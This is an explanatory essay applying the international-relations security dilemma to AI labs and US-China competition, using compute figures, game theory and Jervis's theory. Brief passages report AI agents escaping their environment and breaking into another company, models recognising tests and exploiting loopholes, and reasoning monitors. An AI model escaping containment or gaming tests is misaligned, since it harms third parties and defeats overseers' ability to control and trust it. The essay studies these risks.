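# The security dilemma in AI development: why spending on safety lags behind spending on capabilities

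## The competitors, and what safety and capability spending mean

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one actor's efforts to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond in kind. Two states that only want to be safe can end up in an arms race that leaves both worse off. Some people who study AI, and some who build it, think AI companies and their governments face a similar problem. Each competitor might prefer that everyone move carefully, but none wants to be the only one that does, so work on AI capabilities gets ahead of work on safety.

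Executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving the developer Anthropic because he thought it and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI to do what people intend, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

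### Who competes, and for what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) each of five American frontier developers uses. The unit is the computing power of one H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
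|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more. The growth is clearer, with OpenAI's fleet drawing about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

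The Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. Some of them spend far less than their American competitors. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's spending at $314 million for the first three quarters of 2025 and Anthropic's at roughly $9.7 billion for the year. The Chinese models are still close behind. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model led one set of performance ratings by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Chinese firms also compete hard on price. DeepSeek charged $3.96 for an amount of generated text that cost $20 from Anthropic's flagship model.

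The companies are competing partly for money, and there is a great deal of it. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier. The money goes to whoever has the newest model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. It also puts the company's commitments for rented chips and servers at $417 billion or more, which Anthropic owes even if its next model is late. A developer with such commitments has a strong commercial reason to hurry, even if it has no interest in beating anyone.

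The companies give other reasons too. OpenAI wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that the company sought far more compute than it had first planned because he and his colleagues believed that only developers at the frontier would have any influence over what AGI does to the world. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed to sell shares, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. CNA reports that most Anthropic researchers believe AI needs a trustworthy developer.

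A company that fears what careless rivals would do with AI has a reason to build it first, and its rivals can reason the same way about that company. This motive is also hard to check. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, points to a long history of technology companies saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Profit and mission are both reasons to stay at the frontier, so a developer's presence there is poor evidence of which one motivates it.

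The American and Chinese governments both see AI as critical to their economic and military competitiveness, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), but their aims otherwise differ. América TeVé's *Qué saber sobre la competencia entre EEUU y China* reports that the White House expects AI to help revive American manufacturing and to serve as a military tool. The White House restricts China's access to advanced chips to keep the American lead. President Trump told other Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States would oppose any global regulation that might stifle AI.

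According to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), Chinese officials care most about getting AI into every part of the economy in a form that the state can monitor and steer. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has urged other countries to adopt open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and that he wants China to have a larger say in the world's rules. The Chinese military has the narrower goal of making decisions faster than its adversaries can, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. All of this comes from speeches, journalists and outside analysts, and a government may have aims that it does not announce. Taken at face value, though, the two countries' aims overlap less than the word "race"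 suggests.

### Three uses of compute

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a developer's compute among three uses. It can serve customers, which engineers call inference. It can go to capability research, which makes models more able. Or it can go to safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. If i, x and s stand for the three shares, then

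i + x + s = 1,

and a chip that is busy with one use is not available for the others.

Capability research includes more than training the models that developers release. Developers also run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, show that the final run accounts for less than half of this spending. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, divide the risks of AI into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (including loss of human control over an AI system) and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. Safety research, as discussed here, deals mainly with misuse and loss of control.

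Outsiders can roughly distinguish the compute AI companies use to serve customers from the compute they use for research. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between the two. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on compute for research and development that year and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. But outsiders can't separate safety research from capability research, because none of the spending figures that Epoch AI compiled for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai lists safety separately. Gan's model allocates 50 percent of compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety, but the safety share is an assumption.

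Better bookkeeping would help only so far, because some work serves both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Pachocki counts this method as progress on alignment, meaning getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He also says it was key to training the early AI assistants, which made it the basis of a very profitable product. Spending on it could be recorded as either safety or capabilities. A developer's "safety share" is therefore imprecise until someone specifies what counts as safety and whether the share is of money, staff or compute.

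### Safety as resources and safety as time

Safety can cost a competitor in two ways, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

It can take resources. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its most capable models, which read a model's step-by-step reasoning and flag anything suspicious. The company puts the cost at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute that it monitors, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. (It has not said how much of its total compute it monitors, so nobody can turn this into a safety share.)

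Safety work can also take time. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. On July 20 OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Testing before release also takes time, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

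Safety measures can delay work on a model without using much computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually good data on this. The July pause took both time and computing, since most of the computing that went to Astra, the company's newest model, was used to test safety and security improvements. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and put it under tighter restrictions. Computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the following week. This delayed work on Astra, but computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

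A developer can also spend heavily on safety and still race, and this case matters more. In Gan's model, three developers work through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure that Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not offer as a forecast. If a rule makes every developer raise safety's share of its compute from 5 percent to 25, each step becomes less dangerous. That lets the developers move faster, and all three raise capability research from 50 percent of compute to 75. The chance of catastrophe drops to 53.6 percent. If the developers also settled on a common pace, it would be 4.1 percent.

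The jump to 75 percent is surely too large. It leaves nothing for customers, because serving them earns developers nothing in the model, whereas real developers need the revenue. But the direction of the effect does not look like an artefact, since developers have more reason to move fast when safety work makes speed less dangerous. A company with fast-growing compute may find it fairly easy to give safety a larger share, but waiting lets a rival catch up.

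### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and two of its standard examples recur throughout the debate about AI. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or race. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each developer from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story in which the police offer each of two prisoners a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Applied to A and B it looks like this:

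| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Racing by both is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

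In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other goes after a hare gets nothing.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that racing against a careful rival is now worse than being careful together. That produces two Nash equilibria, one where both players are careful and one where both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability p. Being careful is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so being careful is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, being careful is worth 1 + 2p and racing is worth 2 + 2p, so racing is better by one point however much A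 trusts B.

Good information about each other may be enough to reassure two players in a stag hunt, but two players in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

It is often hard to tell from competitors' statements which game they think they are in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. That reason fits a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma the United States would continue even if China paused. Trump's pride in being the world leader fits the prisoner's dilemma better, because a country that wants above all to be ahead gains from racing against a rival that has stopped.

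Such payoffs come partly from what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who acts, like smoke from a factory. If one developer's haste causes a catastrophe, its competitors suffer too. In Gan's model, three identical developers share the danger, so each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality and separates it from the contest for the prize, the wish to arrive first.

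### The claim in three parts

People who say that competition causes underspending on AI safety are making three claims: that safety gets a small share of spending, that this share should be larger, and that competition is the reason it isn't. The share could be small but adequate, or it could be too small for some other reason.

Measuring safety's share of spending runs into the problems of definition described above. Even if the share is small, whether it is too small depends on what more spending would achieve and whose losses count. Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned in training to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, extra money this year may do little to solve some of the hardest safety problems. Gan's calculation of what developers would choose jointly counts only their own stakes,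 not the public's losses, so developers that cooperated perfectly could still do too little for everyone else.

A company without rivals might also neglect safety, because it thought the danger remote or could not find researchers to hire, so blaming competition requires a comparison with a less competitive world. Some direct testimony does point to competition. Pachocki writes that OpenAI steers its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, and in the same passage he denies that greatly speeding up AI research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing similarly: the company expects to lose to its rivals without self-improving AI, and would slow down only along with the rest of the industry. Both statements are about speed, so they are decent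 evidence that competition reduces the time available for safety work, but much weaker evidence about how it affects safety's share of spending.

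## What the security dilemma is

Two scholars described the security dilemma at about the same time, early in the Cold War. John Herz, a political scientist, coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups with no authority above them fear attack from one another, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the other groups less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. Herz called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

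The British historian Herbert Butterfield put more weight on psychology. According to *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008), he thought people can't grasp how their own peaceful intentions look threatening to others. *`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, reports that Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming their mutual suspicion, while Herz thought adversaries could come to understand each other.

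The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He asked when the dilemma is strong and when it is weak, and most later writers on the subject argue with his answer.

### How fear feeds on itself

The security dilemma starts with the lack of any authority above states. A householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, and can call the police if the bars fail. Governments have no police to call, and no court can hold them to their promises. They also can't bind their successors, so a neighbour that is friendly now may be dangerous in ten years.

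Governments are also unsure of each other's intentions. Booth and Wheeler say this is because most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence, and because nobody can fully know what another person is thinking. Secrecy and deception add to the uncertainty.

A government arms as a precaution. Britain before the First World War lived on imports and needed a navy that could keep the sea lanes open. But such a navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, and the Germans knew that their own trade and colonies would be vulnerable in a quarrel with Britain. When Germany built a large fleet, Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was partly right. Germany did mean its fleet as a weapon against Britain,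 but the British often overlooked how threatening their own fleet seemed to Germany.

The rival has to decide what the new weapons mean and then what to do about them. It can create hostility that neither side wanted by being too suspicious, or leave itself open to coercion by being too trusting. Leaders who think their own good intentions are obvious easily become too suspicious, because they take any objection as a sign of guilt. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that a nation that felt threatened by the new NATO alliance should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

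Finally the rival arms too, and both end up worse off. The reason is not obvious, because if the rival merely matches the build-up, the two might be as safe as before, only poorer. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, noted that Jervis had explained why a state loses what it gained by arming, but not why it ends up less safe than before.

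Part of the answer is that arming changes what the rival believes. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is greedy, which is Glaser's word for a state that wants to expand for reasons other than security. Suppose also that a greedy state always builds up its forces and a merely frightened one does so half the time. When B sees A build, it should raise its estimate to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33 percent.

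B can reach this conclusion without being prejudiced against A. A now has more weapons, but B trusts it less, and B's response will have the same effect on A.

### The cost of being exploited

Jervis thinks the dilemma comes mainly from each side's fear of being exploited if it holds back while the other arms. He makes this argument in words, but a small example with invented numbers shows how it works. A and B each decide whether to arm. Each would most like neither to arm. The two columns differ only in how easily B could conquer A.

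| What happens | Value to A if A is hard to conquer | Value to A if A is easy to conquer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 10 | 10 |
| Only A arms | 8 | 8 |
| Both arm | 4 | 4 |
| Only B arms | 0 | −20 |

Suppose A is 80 percent sure that B will hold back. Arming is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 to A in both columns. If A is hard to conquer, restraint is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so A holds back. If A is easy to conquer, restraint is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so A arms. A is no greedier in the second case and trusts B just as much, but it loses more if it holds back and B arms. With these payoffs, a state needs to be about 67 percent sure of its neighbour before it holds back if it is hard to conquer, and about 92 percent sure if it is easy to conquer.

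The problem gets worse when B knows about A's position. B may be quite safe itself, with the payoffs in the middle column, but it can work out that A will arm. B then does better by arming (4) than by holding back (0). Both get 4 instead of 10 because one of them was vulnerable.

After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could protect itself without threatening other states, but Austria couldn't. Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an aggressor had revealed its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and feared that revolutions elsewhere would spread to it. Its chancellor, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of the Italian states, a claim British leaders rejected.

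### Jervis's two variables

How vulnerable a state is depends a good deal on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether the technology of the time makes it easier and cheaper to attack or to defend. Geography also matters, since oceans and mountains help the defender.

The balance affects how far an arms race goes. Suppose A and B can each cancel a dollar of the other's military spending with 50 cents of their own. If B adds $100 million, A responds with $50 million, B adds another $25 million, and the build-up levels off at a total of $200 million. If cancelling a dollar takes $1.50, the additions grow from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million, and keep growing until one side runs out of money or attacks. The balance also affects crises. If the side that strikes first will probably win, even a government that dreads war has a reason to attack first.

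The other variable is distinguishability, meaning whether others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, can't be used to invade another country. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made an invasion harder to supply in either direction. Where such measures are enough for protection, a peaceful state can choose them and others can see that it has. A state that starts buying offensive weapons instead gives warning of its plans. Jervis thinks a strong defence only eases the dilemma, whereas clear distinguishability comes close to abolishing it.

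The two variables combine in four ways. Jervis doesn't give a real example of each, so some of the examples below are only the closest matches from the history he discusses.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Severe dilemma, with arms races and reasons to strike first. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Milder dilemma, because states can be safe without frightening each other much. Europe's fortress wars, about 1660 to 1740 |
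| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for warnings. Europe in the late 1930s | Little to fear, since peaceful states need only defences. The Pacific after 1922 |

Europe before 1914 comes closest to the worst combination. Prussia's quick victories under Bismarck had persuaded governments that it was advantageous to attack. They kept large armies, committed themselves to alliances in advance and believed that whoever mobilised first could cripple the other side. When war came, the armies attacked each other, but the navies prepared to defend themselves because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it hopeless to attack a fleet in harbour.

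The generals were wrong about the land war, where trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis even says that Europe in the decade after 1900 would have enjoyed the safest of the four combinations if its leaders had understood their own technology. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same article that nobody could have sorted Europe's weapons of that period into offensive and defensive. But his account of 1914 does show that leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can matter more than the actual balance.

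He thinks that, historically, defence has usually had the advantage while offensive and defensive weapons have looked alike. Forts are hard to take, but the armies and mobile guns that support them can also attack. From the later seventeenth century until about 1740, defence regained much of the advantage it had lost to artillery.

For a world where attack is easy but recognisable, Jervis offers only a hypothetical case: two nuclear powers that keep their missiles on submarines and become very good at hunting each other's. The late 1930s are a rough historical match. Most delegations at the disarmament conferences between the wars had agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker, and in 1940 German armour broke through the French lines. But the French and British still believed that defence had the advantage, so they didn't act as they would have if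 everyone had known attack was easy.

Diplomats created the safest combination in the Pacific for a while. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands except Hawaii, on the grounds that defences there threatened nobody. Japan could still have seized the Philippines but could hardly have gone further. The American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without protected bases, past Japanese submarines and destroyers. The arrangement suited both countries while they were content with what they had, but it stopped working once Japan wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

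### What the dilemma is not

An arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for a security dilemma. Two states that want to conquer each other will race, but this is not a security dilemma because each is right about the other's aims. A security dilemma can also arise without new weapons, through alliances or territory. Arthur Balfour, a British prime minister, complained that every few years the general staff found some new region Britain had to guard to protect the approaches to India, and that the approaches kept moving further from India.

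Booth and Wheeler also see no security dilemma once leaders have concluded that another state is a definite threat. They call that a strategic challenge. If the leaders are mistaken and the other state was only defending itself, the result may still be needless hostility. A security dilemma and a strategic challenge look much the same from outside. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, says that hope of gain and fear of loss can produce identical behaviour, so historians have to look in the archives. If the Cold War was a security dilemma, they should find evidence that leaders on both sides would have accepted the status quo, and that they held back from a settlement mainly because they feared the other side would take advantage of it.

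The Cold War mostly fails that test. As far as the archives show, Soviet leaders didn't plan an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe, but they did think history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was but didn't believe they could, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence, which looked like expansion to Moscow. Jervis concludes that the conflict was at best a clash of social systems with elements of the security dilemma. The nuclear arms competition after the mid-1960s is a better example, because both governments were then acting because they feared inferiority, not because they hoped to use superiority.

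He also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but no available arrangement can make them both safe. If each feels secure only with the larger army, for instance, goodwill won't help. Two sides in a deep dilemma haven't missed a chance to make both safe, as they might have in a dilemma that rests on mistrust.

When two states want only security, the security dilemma is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, though people often call it the latter. Neither state is tempted to take advantage of the other's restraint, and the payoffs in the worked example above are of this kind. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* adds that a state that wants only security may still find conquest useful if its neighbour is greedy, because more territory would make it safer. It then has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.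 So the game depends partly on whether a state's neighbour is greedy, which the state may not know.

### Two models with opposite advice

Jervis set out two accounts of how conflicts escalate in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, both sides are frightened and each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Threats confirm the fear, so the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, one side is greedy and looks for signs of weakness. Concessions encourage it, so the other side keeps the peace by being visibly strong.

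Each remedy is dangerous in the other situation. British leaders in the 1930s tended to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War, and they tried to remove those grievances. Jervis, who did much to popularise the spiral model, says this policy was well designed for a Germany that was content with its place, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

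Many states are both greedy and insecure. Glaser argues that unilateral concessions to a greedy, secure adversary are always a mistake. When the adversary is greedy and insecure, restraint gives up some military strength but also removes one of the adversary's reasons for attacking, and which effect is larger depends on the case. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) applies this distinction to American policy towards China and Russia. The standard advice is to deter them if they are greedy, but if they are insecure, policymakers have to consider the security dilemma and "the solution is not so simple".

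A state that doesn't know what it is facing can try to choose measures that work in either case, such as defences that would stop an aggressor without alarming anyone else. Whether such measures exist depends on Jervis's two variables.

### Objections and replies

In a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?", Randall Schweller argued that the idea undermines itself. If every state wants only security, none has anything to fear. If one state is an aggressor, the others are right to arm against it, and their conflict with it isn't a tragic misunderstanding.

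The usual reply is that a state can be afraid even when there is no real aggressor. In the example above, B's suspicion was based on a 20 percent chance that A was greedy, and B would have become just as suspicious if A was harmless. Glaser adds that a greedy state can also be insecure, so a build-up against it may still backfire. These replies seem right about the logic, but Schweller is stronger on the history, because a conflict can look like a mutual mistake until historians check the archives. Jervis's own verdict on the Cold War gives this view some support.

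John Mearsheimer accepts that states fear each other but thinks nothing can remove that fear, because governments can never be sure of one another's present or future intentions. He concludes that they should take whatever power they safely can. As Barry Posen bluntly put it, states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

Kenneth Waltz, whose theory also starts from the lack of any authority above states, rejected Mearsheimer's conclusion. Glaser argues that assuming the worst is a mistake, because it can lead a state to adopt policies that are too provocative. In the worked example, a state that was hard to conquer did better by holding back even though it thought there was a one-in-five chance that its neighbour would arm. It needed only decent odds that the neighbour would hold back too. Mearsheimer's advice makes more sense for a state that one mistake would destroy, so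 much of this disagreement depends on how vulnerable states are.

Many critics have also doubted that anyone can sort weapons into offensive and defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Booth and Wheeler point out that a shield is part of an attack if the same soldier carries a sword. When the United States planned missile defences in the 2000s, critics said the defences could help the country survive retaliation after a first strike. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 likewise depended on anti-aircraft missiles.

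Jervis grants much of this, but he sides with Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary of the time, who said that practical people could still recognise clearly offensive or defensive weapons even without a fine line between the two. Jervis thinks the useful question is whether the attacker or the defender would lose more if neither had a weapon. In 1940, French tanks could have helped stop the German ones, but France wouldn't have needed tanks if Germany had had none. Germany would have needed them to get through the French lines even if France had had none, so banning tanks would have helped the defender. Glaser similarly argues for comparing the offence-defence balance when both sides have a weapon with the balance when neither does.

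Even when states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, they can't always infer a state's motives from the weapons it buys. After 1918 France promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe and could do so only by attacking Germany, so it would have needed offensive forces even though it wanted no more land. Greedy states also buy defences, as Germany did when Hitler fortified its western border. For this reason Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, thinks Jervis's safest combination is a poor one for building trust. When defence is clearly superior, every state buys it, so buying it reveals nothing about what a state wants, and only large concessions will convince others that it is peaceful. Montgomery thinks states can show their motives safely only when others can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage.

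## Does competition in AI between the United States and China fit the concept?

Anyone who thinks the United States and China face a security dilemma over AI has to defend six claims:

1. Both governments want AI largely for protection.
2. One side's progress makes the other less secure.
3. Outsiders can't tell civilian AI from military AI.
4. It pays to be first, or to attack first.
5. Neither government can read the other's intentions.
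6. Safety costs speed.

Jervis's account covers everything on this list except the time that safety work takes. A government that built warships in a hurry spent a lot of money and alarmed its neighbours, but it didn't have to worry that the ships would escape its control. Fear of a rival can explain why a country hurries to build AI, but it explains neglect of safety only if careful work takes time.

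The best-supported claim is that outsiders can't tell what a country's AI is for, and the least supported is that both governments mainly want protection. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines most of the other claims in five papers for RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The papers reach different conclusions about several of these claims.

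### Protection or dominance

American officials give both fear and ambition as reasons to hurry. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's fear that Americans who paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." But in its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House made global dominance its primary goal and promised economic and military benefits to whichever country had the largest AI industry. A state that wanted only to be safe would seek dominance only if it thought nothing less would protect it, which is roughly Mearsheimer's view of all great powers.

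China's declared aims are gentler. In Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning says that AI should not become an arena of confrontation. Any government could say that without acting on it, so China's behaviour is better evidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, if they expected to copy it quickly and put it to better use.

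This shows how China is pursuing AI, but not what it would do with it. Beijing claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. It regards this as defending its own territory, but Washington regards it as an attempt to change the status quo. Both countries look like Glaser's mixed case, a state that is insecure and also wants more than security. If so, the security dilemma can explain some of their competition, but probably not all.

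### What a lead would threaten

One side's progress in AI endangers the other only if the leader can use its lead against its rival. The most extreme fear is that a country with much better AI could neutralize its rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks this is very unlikely, and he intends his argument to apply to everything from current models to superintelligence.

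The country with better AI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. To destroy them it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, with a huge amount of equipment that nobody could ever test together under real conditions. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an attack has a thousand independent steps, all of which have to succeed, and that each works 99.9 percent of the time. The whole attack then works with probability

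0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

For a 99 percent chance of overall success, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. These figures are not an estimate for a real attack, which would have backups. But the defender can also make the attack harder, for example by adding decoys.

Missile defence is no easier, because an opponent can use missiles that change course unpredictably or deliver its bombs without missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers get large quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and could perhaps do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

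If Fearon is right, even an enormous economic lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. In a conflict between nuclear powers, the weaker side can prevail if it cares more about the outcome and is therefore willing to accept a greater risk of nuclear war.

Fearon has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he doubts this is possible. He also doesn't assess the danger from AI with aims of its own. A country that feared for its deterrent might build more weapons or handle them more dangerously, so AI could start a nuclear arms race even if it never made a first strike practical.

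A lead in AI could matter more in a conventional war over territory that neither side would risk its cities for. China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that the technology would favour the defender once both sides had it, because an attacker has to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit it. By Jervis's reasoning, that would make the security dilemma milder.

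AI may favour attackers in other areas. Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. But that threat comes from third parties, so it gives Washington and Beijing a reason to cooperate.

Mueller argues that decisions about war depend on what leaders believe AI can do, even if they are wrong, much as decisions in 1914 depended on what leaders believed. If Chinese leaders thought American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, that belief could lead to war even if it were false. Mueller therefore advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. He also notes that the American government has only limited influence over such claims, because companies and individuals that want to attract investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

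### The value of being first

The American lead is small in models and large in compute. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites the Stanford figure mentioned earlier, a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the gap had earlier narrowed from nine percent to two in thirteen months. If the two figures are comparable, the gap stopped narrowing after that.

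Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, relays a Fortune report that puts American companies months ahead, an estimate of time that a percentage gap in ratings can't provide. It also gives a White House figure of 74 percent for the American share of the world's compute. Even if China had all the rest, the United States would have 2.8 times as much. According to the same report, some Chinese models can do about 75 percent of the engineering tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at around a fifth of the American cost. The American models are still better at the hardest tasks.

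Arbel and Tokson think the United States' large advantage in compute gives it a lead of only months because knowledge spreads to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, which improved its answers. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model. Companies can also train a model on a rival's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

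If the competition fits the concept, a country that speeds up may lead its rival to speed up too. Arbel and Tokson conclude that AI has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings little reward. They admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy, whereas much of the knowledge behind AI spreads through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

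The big exception would be AI that improves itself. A country that got there a few months early might pull further ahead each month. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because progress in most technologies gets harder and because chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. But a shortage of chips would benefit the country that has most of them. OpenAI is already steering its research towards self-improving AI. Whether a country benefits from being first depends heavily on whether self-improvement would widen its lead, which is still unsettled.

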